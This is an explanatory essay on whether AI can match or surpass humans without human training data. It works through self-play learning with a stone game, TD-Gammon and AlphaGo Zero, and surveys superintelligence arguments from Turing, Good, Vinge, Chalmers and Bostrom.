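# Can AI Reach Human Level Without Human Data, and How High Can Intelligence Go?

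## What counts as learning without human data

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn a skill from data instead of following instructions a programmer wrote out in full. People made the data for most well-known systems. A chatbot, for example, begins as a network trained on books, web pages and code, and people then grade its answers. A smaller group of systems has learned by practice, and a few of these have beaten the best human players at board games without seeing any human games. One is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the London company DeepMind. Silver and Hassabis (2017), two of its makers, described its method in *AlphaGo Zero* as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

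Results like this raise the questions of how a machine that learns only from people could surpass them, and where a machine that learns without them would stop. David Silver, who led much of the work, has long treated the first question as a reason to change methods. According to Physics World, he told an audience in Heidelberg that giving an AI existing human knowledge does not answer how it can learn to solve problems for itself. Fortune (2026) described him as one of the most dogmatic proponents of learning by trial and error, which he held to be the only route to AI that surpasses human knowledge. Investors have now backed that view by funding Silver's new company, whose stated aim is superintelligence. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, put its first funding round at $1.1 billion, the largest of its kind in Europe.

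People use the phrase "without human data" loosely, and much depends on what it means. From here on, "human data" means training data that records what people did, wrote or judged. The rules of a game and a programmer's design choices are human input, but not human data. A system learns from scratch if it starts from random parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and trains on no human data at any stage.

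### A game with five stones

In a game small enough to work out by hand, two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of five, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A program that starts with only these rules can become a perfect player through reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. Here the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

The program keeps a table with its estimate, for each pile size, of the chance that the player about to move will win. This estimate is the *value* of the position. An empty pile has value 0, because the opponent has just taken the last stone. Every other pile starts at 0.5, which is a guess. The program's *policy* is its way of choosing a move. A simple policy uses the table to leave the opponent the pile with the lowest value, but occasionally tries the other move so that neglected moves are tested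 too.

No opponent is needed. In self-play the program takes both sides and so generates its own experience. After each move, apart from the experimental ones, it shifts the value of the pile it faced a little way toward what the move led to:

V(n) ← V(n) + α[(1 − V(m)) − V(n)]

Here n is the number of stones before the move, m is the number left after it, and α is a small step size, say 0.1. The update uses 1 − V(m) because a good position for the opponent is a bad one for the mover. The first time a player faces a single stone and takes it, V(1) rises from 0.5 to 0.55. Over many games, V(1) and V(2) climb toward 1. V(3) then falls toward 0, since either move from three stones leaves the opponent one or two. Then V(4) and V(5) climb, because the program can leave three stones from either position. The program has now found the winning opening, which is to take two, without being shown it.

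Tree search reaches the same answer by looking ahead. From five stones, taking two leaves the opponent with three, which is a losing position. If the program takes one instead, the opponent can take one more and leave the program with three. The whole game can go only eight ways, so a program can check them all. Go has far too many possible games for that, so learning and search have to support each other. The program uses its policy to choose which lines to follow, and where the search stops, it uses its value estimate in place of playing out the rest of the game.

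AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, works this way. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used one neural network that takes in a position and puts out move probabilities **p** (the policy) and an expected result v (the value). During training, 800 simulated lines of play before each move turned **p** into a better set of probabilities, **π**. When the game ended with result z, the training procedure adjusted the network's parameters θ to reduce

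l = (z − v)² − **π**·log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The squared term pulls the predicted result toward the real one. The logarithmic term pulls the network's initial move probabilities toward those produced by the search, and the last term keeps the parameters from growing too large. A better network improves the search, which then provides better training targets for the network. Quanta Magazine (2017) credited AlphaGo Zero's surprisingly quick learning to this loop.

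### What people still put in

Silver and Hassabis wrote of a long-standing ambition to reach superhuman performance "with no human input". AlphaGo Zero did not literally achieve this, and it is hard to see how any system could. Human input enters a learning system in at least seven ways. The right-hand column below draws on the domain knowledge and training details that Silver and colleagues listed for AlphaZero.

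| Route | What people supply | In AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Human moves, text or actions to learn from | None |
| Ratings | Human judgements of the system's output | None |
| Rules | Which actions are legal and what they lead to | The full rules of each game |
| Reward | The number that training maximises | +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss |
| Simulator | Somewhere to practise | An exact model of the game, good for 44 million games of chess |
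| Architecture | The form of the network and of the search | Inputs and outputs laid out to match the board; a built-in tree search |
| Settings | The numbers that govern training | Exploration noise scaled to the usual number of legal moves; a cap on game length |

Only examples and ratings are human data. Take both away and the other five routes stay open.

The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that AlphaGo Zero was not a blank slate. He wrote cognition as a function f(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*) of innate algorithms, innate forms of representation, innate knowledge and experience. A true blank slate would set *r* and *k* to zero, keep *a* minimal, and leave everything else to experience. AlphaGo Zero's programmers built in the tree search, the rules and the board. They chose convolutional layers, which recognise the same pattern wherever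 it appears. They also built in the fact that a rotated or mirrored Go position is still the same position, and left this out for chess because they knew it doesn't hold there.

Marcus went further and credited part of the program's strength to this built-in structure. He compared the program with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which had no rules, no tree search, and no game-specific representation beyond pixels, score and joystick moves. He suspected that DeepMind had tried that system on Go and failed, which is a reasonable guess, but he had no result to cite.

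Later work has shown that engineers can remove some of these inputs one at a time. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on fair contests between people and machines, objected that AlphaZero, unlike humans, could not learn tree search or the rules of the game. Kahn (2020) reported in *DeepMind unveils new details of game-mastering A.I* that DeepMind's MuZero had since reached superhuman play in chess, Go, shogi and many Atari games without being given the rules. Its designers did keep the tree search. Even the learning rule, the formula by which experience changes the network, need not come from a person. The survey *Automated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes one discovered by a machine that outscored MuZero on 57 Atari games and then, without modification, beat published methods on a second set of games.

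Marcus is right about the blank slate, and "no human input" is an overstatement. His objection is weaker against the claim about human *data*. Examples and ratings carry people's opinions about which moves are good, including mistaken ones, while the rules of Go determine who has won without favoring any opening. If learning from people limits a system to their level, the examples and ratings are the likely cause.

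The distinction between learning with and without human data is not perfectly clean. AlphaGo Zero's designers knew Go and its programs well (one of them, Fan Hui, had been European Go champion four times), and they presumably picked designs that suited the game. A more serious problem is that human data can enter through the reward. A few lines of code can score a finished game of Go, but nobody has code that can score an essay as reliably, so engineers usually build the reward from human ratings. A system that trains on that reward is learning from human data even if it never sees a human essay. So is a system that trains in a simulator built from recordings of human behaviour.

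### Which humans, and by how much

The term "human level" is vague unless it specifies which humans. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as outperforming large groups of experts on virtually every task. They illustrate the ASI standard with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem using 2010 technology. The date matters because better tools raise the human standard. Without a fixed date, humans could in principle match any superintelligence by first building one.

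Here, human level means performance equal to that of a stated group on a stated task, and superhuman means better than the best human on a stated task. Reaching either level on one task does not imply reaching it on another. AlphaZero used a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that one trained for chess cannot play Go well.

For games there is a standard yardstick, the Elo rating. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

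expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a gap of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 gives 0.76. Over a hundred games that is 76 points, which might be 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. For a gap of 400, 10^(−1) is 0.1, and 1/1.1 gives 0.91. Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten. The international chess federation works from a printed table, to which this formula, according to FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, is a close approximation. The current table in the rating regulations of FIDE (2023) has 0.76 and 0.92 for the same two gaps.

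The formula also shows that "human level" covers a wide range. FIDE publishes ratings from 1400 upward, and its tournament registration rules refer to players above 2700. Under the formula, a 1400 player is expected to score about one point in 1,800 games against a 2700 player. A program could surpass one rated human and still be nearly 1,300 points below another.

Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful (FIDE calls the scale arbitrary), so a rating shows how strong a player is relative to other players but not how far they are from perfect play. Silver and colleagues also note that the many draws in high-level chess tend to compress the scale compared with shogi or Go.

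### Three claims, three ceilings

People often confuse three claims about what AI can do without human data. The weakest is that a system can *match* people on some task. A stronger one is that it can *exceed* the best of them on that task. The strongest is that a system could *greatly* exceed people across most of what they do. A Go program that trains from scratch and beats the world champion establishes the first two claims for Go. It is at most suggestive evidence for the third, and much of the debate is about how strong that evidence is.

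Surpassing people is also a separate matter from learning without their data. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol started from thousands of human games and learned to play better than the people in them. The first half of the opening puzzle is therefore too simple, because a system can start from human examples and still surpass the people who made them, provided that another signal, such as winning, also guides its training.

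"Ceiling" also needs a careful definition, because at least three different things can stop a system from improving. The game of stones illustrates two of them. Suppose a program learns only by copying a player who always takes one stone. Even a perfect copy will open by leaving four stones, and a competent opponent will beat it every time. Here the *training data* set the ceiling, and another source of experience would raise it.

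Now suppose the program has learned to leave three stones. It plays perfectly, as does any child who knows the trick. More intelligence can't improve on that result, because the task itself sets the ceiling. Even the most intelligent player would lose to that child when moving second from five stones. Chess also has a ceiling, though a much higher one. Players have long believed that chess is a draw with best play on both sides. If they are right, even a perfect player would score only half the points against an opponent who never errs. When a program's rating stops rising, the curve looks much the same whether the limit comes from the data or the game. To find out which, researchers have to change the data or, where perfect play is known, compare the program's play with it.

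*Physics and logic* set the last ceiling, which applies to every system on every task. Computation takes time and energy, some problems need more steps than any computer could carry out, and some have no general procedure for solving them. Genewein and colleagues expect machines to go well beyond human ability, but they maintain that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. One limit they list is how much any learner can extract from a given amount of data.

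That limit on data matters most outside games. In the stone game, the rules determine everything, so a program can work out all there is to know without observing the world. But most of what people know is contingent information, meaning facts about one particular world, such as the French word for "stone", the melting point of tin and the name of last year's Go champion. A system can't produce these facts by computation alone, so it has to observe them or get them from someone who has.

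## Early arguments that humans are not the upper limit, 1950–2014

Decades before any program beat a Go champion, a few mathematicians and philosophers argued that machines could become more intelligent than people. They reasoned from what they knew about evolution, brains and computers.

### From Turing to Bostrom

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) framed the debate in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a paper mostly about machines matching people. He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would fool an average judge at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questions.

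Turing did not think humans were guaranteed a place above machines. One objection held that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope they are impossible. He traced this objection to a wish to see humans as necessarily superior, and thought people who felt this way needed consolation more than refutation. He also compared minds to atomic piles. Most human minds, he said, are "subcritical", because an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a few can turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could also turn one idea into a theory, and admitted that the comparison was not an argument.

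He planned to build a thinking machine by starting with something like a child's mind and educating it. He had tried teaching such a machine by reward and punishment, and saw that a teacher who uses nothing else can convey no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. He therefore wanted the teacher to use language as well, so his machine would have learned from human data. Self-play programs later avoided this limit by playing millions of games that no teacher had to grade.

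Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, put his case to the panel of a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes a blunter warning Turing gave the same year, that a thinking machine might be more intelligent than people, "and then where should we be?" Turing added that people ought to feel humbled as a species, even if they could keep such machines subservient by switching off the power at the right moments.

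Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, pointed out that people had used machines far stronger than their own muscles for over a century, and asked why machines should not surpass their brains too. The statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, extended the idea from one such machine to a series of them, predicting an "explosion" once people had a machine good enough to design a better one.

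*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the version of this argument that later writers quote. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do better still. The first one would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it told them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

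Good's argument starts from a machine defined as already better than everyone at everything. It describes what would follow from such a machine but gives no reason to think that one is possible.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up", people might merge closely with their computers, or biologists might improve the brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. His main evidence was the steady improvement of computer hardware.

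The philosopher David Chalmers turned all this into an argument with numbered premises, so that a critic has to choose which one to deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

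1. People will build AI within centuries, unless a defeater intervenes.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, with the same exception.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, again barring defeaters.
4. So AI++ will arrive within centuries, unless a defeater gets in the way.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war or a decision not to.

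Chalmers supported the first premise with the argument from evolution, discussed below, and with the argument that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second premise depends on how people first build AI. If they use a method they can easily improve, such as machine learning, improving it should produce AI+. Simulating a brain is different, because a more accurate simulation only gives a more accurate copy of the same mind.

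The third premise, Good's explosion, rests on an assumption that Chalmers called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain instead led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the improvements would never stop, but they would add up to a system only about 21% better than the original. Chalmers thought the thesis was plausible but admitted that it might be false.

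All three premises assume that intelligence is a single quantity that can be compared across very different systems. Chalmers showed how to avoid this assumption with an argument that requires one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and some link between that ability and others that people care about. How strong the links are is an open question. The same question applies to a superhuman Go program, whose skill at Go may or may not be linked to other abilities.

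In *Superintelligence*, the last of these texts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) distinguished three kinds of mind greater than ours. A *speed superintelligence* does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of thinking in about nine hours. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, by at least the margin that separates humans from chimpanzees or dolphins.

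The first two forms overlap. *Superintelligence 5*, notes for an online reading group on the book, suggests that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable crowd can, without dividing up the task or communicating. Quality is harder to define. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, argues that Bostrom never gives a measurable definition of intelligence. That criticism is fair for "vastly smarter" but weaker for speed and numbers, which people can measure.

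Between them these writers relied on three arguments, which rest on different facts and have different gaps.

### The argument from evolution

Natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer, a teacher or any intelligent behaviour to copy. It favoured whatever left more descendants, so a cleverer brain had to help reproduction enough to outweigh its drawbacks. An adult's brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a newborn's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. An engineer building a machine faces neither restriction. Better minds than ours are possible unless the best possible mind happens to be one that fits inside a human skull.

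Chalmers argued that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper bound on intelligence. Bostrom went further and suggested that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", because we were the first to be capable of it. Culture changes much faster than genes, so the first species able to build a civilization will build one long before selection has had time to improve its brain much further.

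A critic can reply that humans might be at a local peak, where every small change makes the mind worse even though better designs exist. Chalmers gave two reasonable answers, though neither is a proof. He argued that minds can vary in an enormous number of ways, so some path of small improvements probably exists, and that a designer can jump to a distant design, while evolution has to move in small steps.

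The argument so far is only about whether intelligence can exceed the human level. Chalmers also argued that people could build human-level intelligence, because if evolution produced it without foresight, intelligent engineers should be able to produce it much faster. Turing had made a similar point in 1950, when he wrote that an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that fixes it instead of waiting for a random mutation.

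This second use is more vulnerable, because anyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve must live on a planet where it did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises 2012 work by Carl Shulman and Bostrom on this problem. Whether intelligence arises on one Earth-like planet in ten or on one in 10^1,000, all observers will find that it evolved on their own, so our existence does not tell us how hard the process was. Shulman and Bostrom found evidence free of this bias in animals such as octopuses, crows and elephants, which evolved traits related to intelligence separately from us, and they concluded that the argument survives.

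How much those animals support the argument is debatable. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris holds that evolution keeps arriving at the same solutions and that human-like intelligence was probable. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) cites him but concludes that nature has little capacity for human-like intelligence. Crows and octopuses show that some components of this intelligence evolved more than once, but as far as anyone knows, the full combination evolved only once. If luck played a large part, engineers may find human-level intelligence harder to build than Chalmers expected, but that would not reduce how far intelligence could exceed ours.

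Evolution also had resources that no laboratory can match. It ran for billions of years on a whole planet, and every organism faced real consequences. In Vinge's words, "the world acts as its own simulator". A program that practises in an artificial world gets only what the programmer put there. That is enough for a board game, but it doesn't include the contingent information a mind needs to cope with weather, diseases and other minds.

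Another complication in using evolution as proof that intelligence needs no human data is that people get much of their adult ability from those around them. Turing divided an adult mind into its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. Natural selection accounts for the first, and it produced a very good learner without a teacher. The other two include years of listening to, copying and being corrected by other people.

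### The argument from hardware

Turing estimated in 1950 that machine parts worked about a thousand times faster than the corresponding nerve cells. Good later expected a ratio of about a million, and in 2014 Bostrom put it at ten million. The table uses Bostrom's figures, and its third row gives the maximum width of a system if a signal must cross it and return within a hundredth of a second.

| | Human brain | Electronics | Ratio |
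|---|---|---|---|
| Operating rate of one part | About 200 per second | About 2 billion per second | 10 million |
| Signal speed | Up to 120 metres per second | 300 million metres per second, using light | 2.5 million |
| Greatest width for a fast round trip | 60 centimetres | 1,500 kilometres | 2.5 million |
| Number of parts | Just under 100 billion neurons, in a skull | As many as people can build, power and cool | No fixed ratio |

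These numbers compare parts. A brain makes up for slow parts by using billions of them at once, so its total capacity is a fairer measure. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimated it by multiplication:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits per signal ≈ 10^17 operations a second

He treated this as close to an upper bound, because the brain seems to have a lot of redundancy. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated the computing needed to do the work of the retina and scaled it up to the whole brain, which gave 10^14, a thousand times lower. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 1.5 × 10^12, well short of either estimate, but supercomputers have since passed both.

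The comparison is sound in that electronics can be faster and larger than a brain, but whether that makes a machine more intelligent depends on its software. Chalmers thought software was the main obstacle to AI, and the example of large-brained animals supports his view. A sperm whale's brain is about five times the size of ours, and Bostrom thought that whales and elephants probably have more raw computing power than people.

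Speed has a similar limitation. Vinge called a mind that only thinks faster than ours "weakly superhuman" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something that differs from us in more than speed. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of being a dog would add up to a single human insight.

The doubt is weaker for a human mind. People do reach insights if they have enough time, so a person who could think for a thousand years between breakfast and dinner would be formidable. But thinking faster would not make experiments finish sooner. To a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours, a three-week laboratory experiment would seem to take about 575 years.

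### The argument from variation

Modest differences in ability between people can have large effects. Chalmers gave the example of Turing, who helped design the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. If a mind as good as the best human one ran as software, its owners could copy it thousands of times, run the copies faster, and let them share what they learned. The group would have abilities that no person has, even though no single copy would be smarter than the original.

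Bostrom imagined a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If a scientist of Einstein's or Newton's calibre appears once in every 10 billion people, that planet would have 700,000 of them alive at the same time. He thought such a civilization would count as a collective superintelligence.

The argument assumes a mind that already runs on a computer, since copying requires one, and human variation does not justify that assumption. Human variation also shows only that intelligence comes in degrees. It does not show whether intelligence can exceed that of the most intelligent person who has ever lived. Bostrom tried to fill this gap by looking at abilities that some people lack. A person with congenital amusia, for example, can be normal in every other way and still be unable to recognise a simple tune. There may be talents that all humans lack, and nobody would notice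 because nobody has them. This is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, though it is hard to turn into evidence.

It is also unclear how much a crowd of copies would achieve. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances in science and technology and found that the number per scientist had fallen by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The commenter blamed poor organization, which copies that share memories might avoid. Another reader thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. If so, the copies would face the same hard problems. The count is one person's informal tally and doesn't show which explanation is right, but it suggests that 700,000 Einsteins would make fewer than 700,000 times as many discoveries as one.

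To meet Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence, the copies would also have to outperform large groups of real experts, who have the advantage of knowing different things.

### Gödel's theorem and the claim that machines must fall short

One opposing argument holds that machines can never match human mathematical insight. It starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and mechanical rules of proof. For any such system F that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G. If F did prove G, then G would be false, and F could also prove that G is false, which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

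The philosopher J. R. Lucas applied this to minds in 1961. Suppose that a machine's mathematical output is exactly what F can prove. The machine cannot prove G, but a person who follows the reasoning above can see that G is true. Lucas argued that the same procedure works for any machine, so no machine is equivalent to a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the idea further and in 1994 argued that no computer could ever reproduce human thought. Vinge listed Penrose's argument among the reasons why his singularity might never happen.

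Turing had already answered the basic version in 1950. He wrote that the theorem sets limits for each particular machine, but that nobody had proved the human intellect is free of similar limits. He also pointed out that people often give wrong answers, and that a person who catches out one machine has beaten only that machine, since another might answer the same question correctly.

A reply usually credited to the philosopher Hilary Putnam is that the person knows only that if F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove this conditional as well. To drop the "if", the person has to know that F is consistent, and nobody has any way of knowing that for a system as complicated as a human brain or a machine of similar power. If the person just trusts that F is consistent, a machine could do the same by adding G to its axioms. The enlarged system would have a new unprovable statement, and the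 person would have to repeat the argument.

Chalmers added that even if Penrose were right about computers, engineers might still build an artificial mind. Penrose thought the brain relied on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he took these to be physical, so people could in principle build a device that uses them.

The argument also does little to show whether humans or machines would be better at mathematics. Gödel's statements are specially constructed, and mathematicians mostly work on other problems. A machine could fail to prove its own G and still solve every problem that human mathematicians have solved, and many they have not.

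## Games learned from the rules alone, 1992–2019

### Checkers and backgammon

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote one of the first programs that improved by playing against itself. The program, described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959), looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it reached with a weighted sum of terms, such as which side had more pieces and which had more freedom to move. It acted as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. If Alpha kept losing, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, a drastic change meant to get it out of a dead end.

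Alpha saved its score for a position, looked ahead again a move later, and adjusted its weights so that the first score would have been closer to the second. After 28 games the program was close to "a better-than-average player", although it still could not win an ending with two kings against one. Samuel concluded that eight or ten hours of play were enough for a computer to learn to play better than its programmer. But the program could only weigh terms from a list of 38 that he had supplied, using 16 at a time. He wanted it to invent its own terms but had found no satisfactory way to do this.

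Three decades later Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, tried a neural network instead. *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* used backgammon to test whether a method that learns from the difference between successive predictions could handle complex problems. Each turn in backgammon has 21 possible dice rolls and about 20 legal moves for each roll, so a program can't search far ahead, and good play depends mostly on judging positions well.

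Tesauro's program, TD-Gammon, played both sides. After each move its network estimated how the game would end. If Y is that estimate and w stands for the network's weights, the program changed the weights after move t by

Δw = α(Y_{t+1} − Y_t) · Σ_{k=1…t} λ^(t−k) ∇Y_k

The term in brackets is the new estimate minus the old one. The gradient ∇Y_k is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate for position k, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much the difference in brackets affects earlier positions. Suppose the estimated chance of winning rises from 0.60 to 0.70 and λ is 0.7. The program then adjusts the weights to raise the estimate for the latest position in proportion to 0.10, the one before it in proportion to 0.07, and the one before that in proportion to 0.049. At the end of the game the actual result replaces the next estimate, so the network learns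 to predict who wins and not just to make its estimates consistent with one another.

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reported that a backgammon network which received only the number of pieces at each location reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. Its weights were random at first, and its early games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, where people usually need 50 or 60. After training, it was about as good as Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and also had hand-made features describing expert concepts. The new network had developed some useful features of its own.

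Tesauro then gave the new program Neurogammon's features, such as the strength of a blockade and the probability of being hit, and its play improved greatly. Later versions also looked ahead two moves. In 1991, version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players, about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.0 lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992, and version 2.1 lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games.

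No version trained on human games, so by the definition used here all of them learned without human data. But the version that played nearly as well as the best humans used features designed by a person, and the version that learned from the raw board alone was much weaker.

TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For 30 years, experts had played certain opening rolls by moving a piece to a risky but promising spot. The program chose a different move, which did better in "rollouts", where the program played each option to the end thousands of times. Rollouts by the same program are weak evidence on their own, but a few top players then tried the move and did well in tournaments, and soon almost everyone was playing it. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, wrote that the program's judgement of positions was "far better than mine".

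Tesauro thought the dice had made learning easier because they forced the program into varied positions and ensured that even random games ended. In a game without dice, a program that plays itself might see only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that works against itself. For such games, he suggested adding randomness from outside.

Others did try self-play in such games. According to Silver and colleagues, the chess program Meep started with random weights, trained by self-play, and beat international masters in 13 of 15 games. It still relied on features that people had written.

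### AlphaGo and its human games

Go was harder. Self-play had taken earlier programs only to a weak amateur level, and no one had been able to write down what makes a position good. DeepMind's AlphaGo got around this by training first on human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains how AlphaGo worked and introduces its successor.

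AlphaGo combined two networks with a tree search. DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it by self-play. The value network learned to predict the winner of games that the program played against itself. The search also used rollouts, quick games played to the end with a simpler policy. In October 2015 this system beat the European champion, Fan Hui. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in March 2016.

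Whether AlphaGo needed to start from human games was an open question until DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero trained on no human games. It also had no rollouts and no hand-made features beyond the layout of the board, and a single network did the work of the earlier two. Training repeated the following cycle:

1. The network takes in 17 grids of zeros and ones, each the size of the board. They show both players' stones now and in the seven previous positions, and whose turn it is. It puts out 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing, and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win).
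2. The program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. Each follows promising moves until it reaches a position that is not yet in the search tree. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the averages for the moves that led there.
3. The program plays a move. For the first 30 moves of a game it picks at random in proportion to how often the search visited each move, and after that it takes the most visited one. It also adds noise to the network's probabilities, which supplies the variety that dice gave TD-Gammon.
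4. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move toward the visit counts and its value moves toward the real result.
6. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network plays 400 games against the best one so far. It takes over the job of producing games only if it wins more than 55% of them.

The search has to balance moves that have done well so far against moves that it has barely tried. In position s, each simulation chooses the move a with the highest value of

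Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the average value of the positions reached through that move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of visits to it so far, ΣN is the number of visits to all moves combined, and c is a constant. The second part is a bonus for moves with a high probability but few visits. It shrinks as a move's visits accumulate, so Q eventually counts for more than P.

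Suppose there are only three legal moves, c is 1.25, and the search has run 100 simulations:

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.30 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | −0.10 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

For B the bonus is 1.25 × 0.30 × 10 / 26, or 0.14. The network gave A the highest probability, but B has the highest total, so the next simulation tries B. If it reaches a position worth 0.46, B's average rises from 0.20 to (25 × 0.20 + 0.46) / 26 = 0.21, and its visit count becomes 26.

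If the averages then stayed the same, 1,600 simulations would visit A about 246 times, B about 1,339 times and C about 15 times. Dividing by 1,600 gives the training targets **π**, which are 0.15 for A, 0.84 for B and 0.01 for C. The network had given A a probability of 0.60, far above its target. In the loss function given earlier for AlphaZero, which AlphaGo Zero also uses, the term −**π**·log **p** is 1.11 here. It would fall to 0.48, its minimum for these targets, if the network's probabilities matched them exactly. The loss also has a term for the value prediction, which is (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81 if the network predicted 0.10 and the player went on to win.

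The network can learn from a search that uses the same network because the search uses more information. The 0.60 for A came from evaluating one position once, while the 0.84 for B draws on hundreds of later positions, where the consequences of a move are easier to see. Near the end of a game, the search can also use the exact result. Training teaches the network to find in one evaluation what previously took a search.

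Search made a large difference even after training had finished. Silver and colleagues rated the final network at 3,055 Elo when it played its most probable move and 5,185 when it searched.

The search can still be wrong, because averaging removes only errors that differ from one position to the next. If the network makes the same error in every position along a line of play, the error remains. Only actual game results can correct it, and only if self-play reaches positions where the error changes who wins.

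### What AlphaGo Zero achieved

The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. A person who played five games a day for fifty years would play about 91,000. With 0.4 seconds of search per move, a 200-move game takes 80 seconds, so playing all the games one at a time would have taken more than 12 years. DeepMind finished in three days by playing many games at once.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0 under the conditions of Lee's match, with two hours for each player. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), while its opponent used 48.

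The second run used a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. Its main opponent was AlphaGo Master, which used the same kind of network and the same learning method but began by training on human games.

| Version | Human games in training | Hardware in play | Result | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 176 GPUs | Beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 48 TPUs | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 3,739 |
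| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4 TPUs | Beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 4 TPUs | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 5,185 |

The last two rows don't quite show that human data held AlphaGo Master back. Master used human data, but it also kept the hand-made features and rollouts of the earlier versions, and any of these might explain the gap. Master also won 60 games in a row against some of the best players in the world after starting with human games, which is evidence against treating human data as a simple limit.

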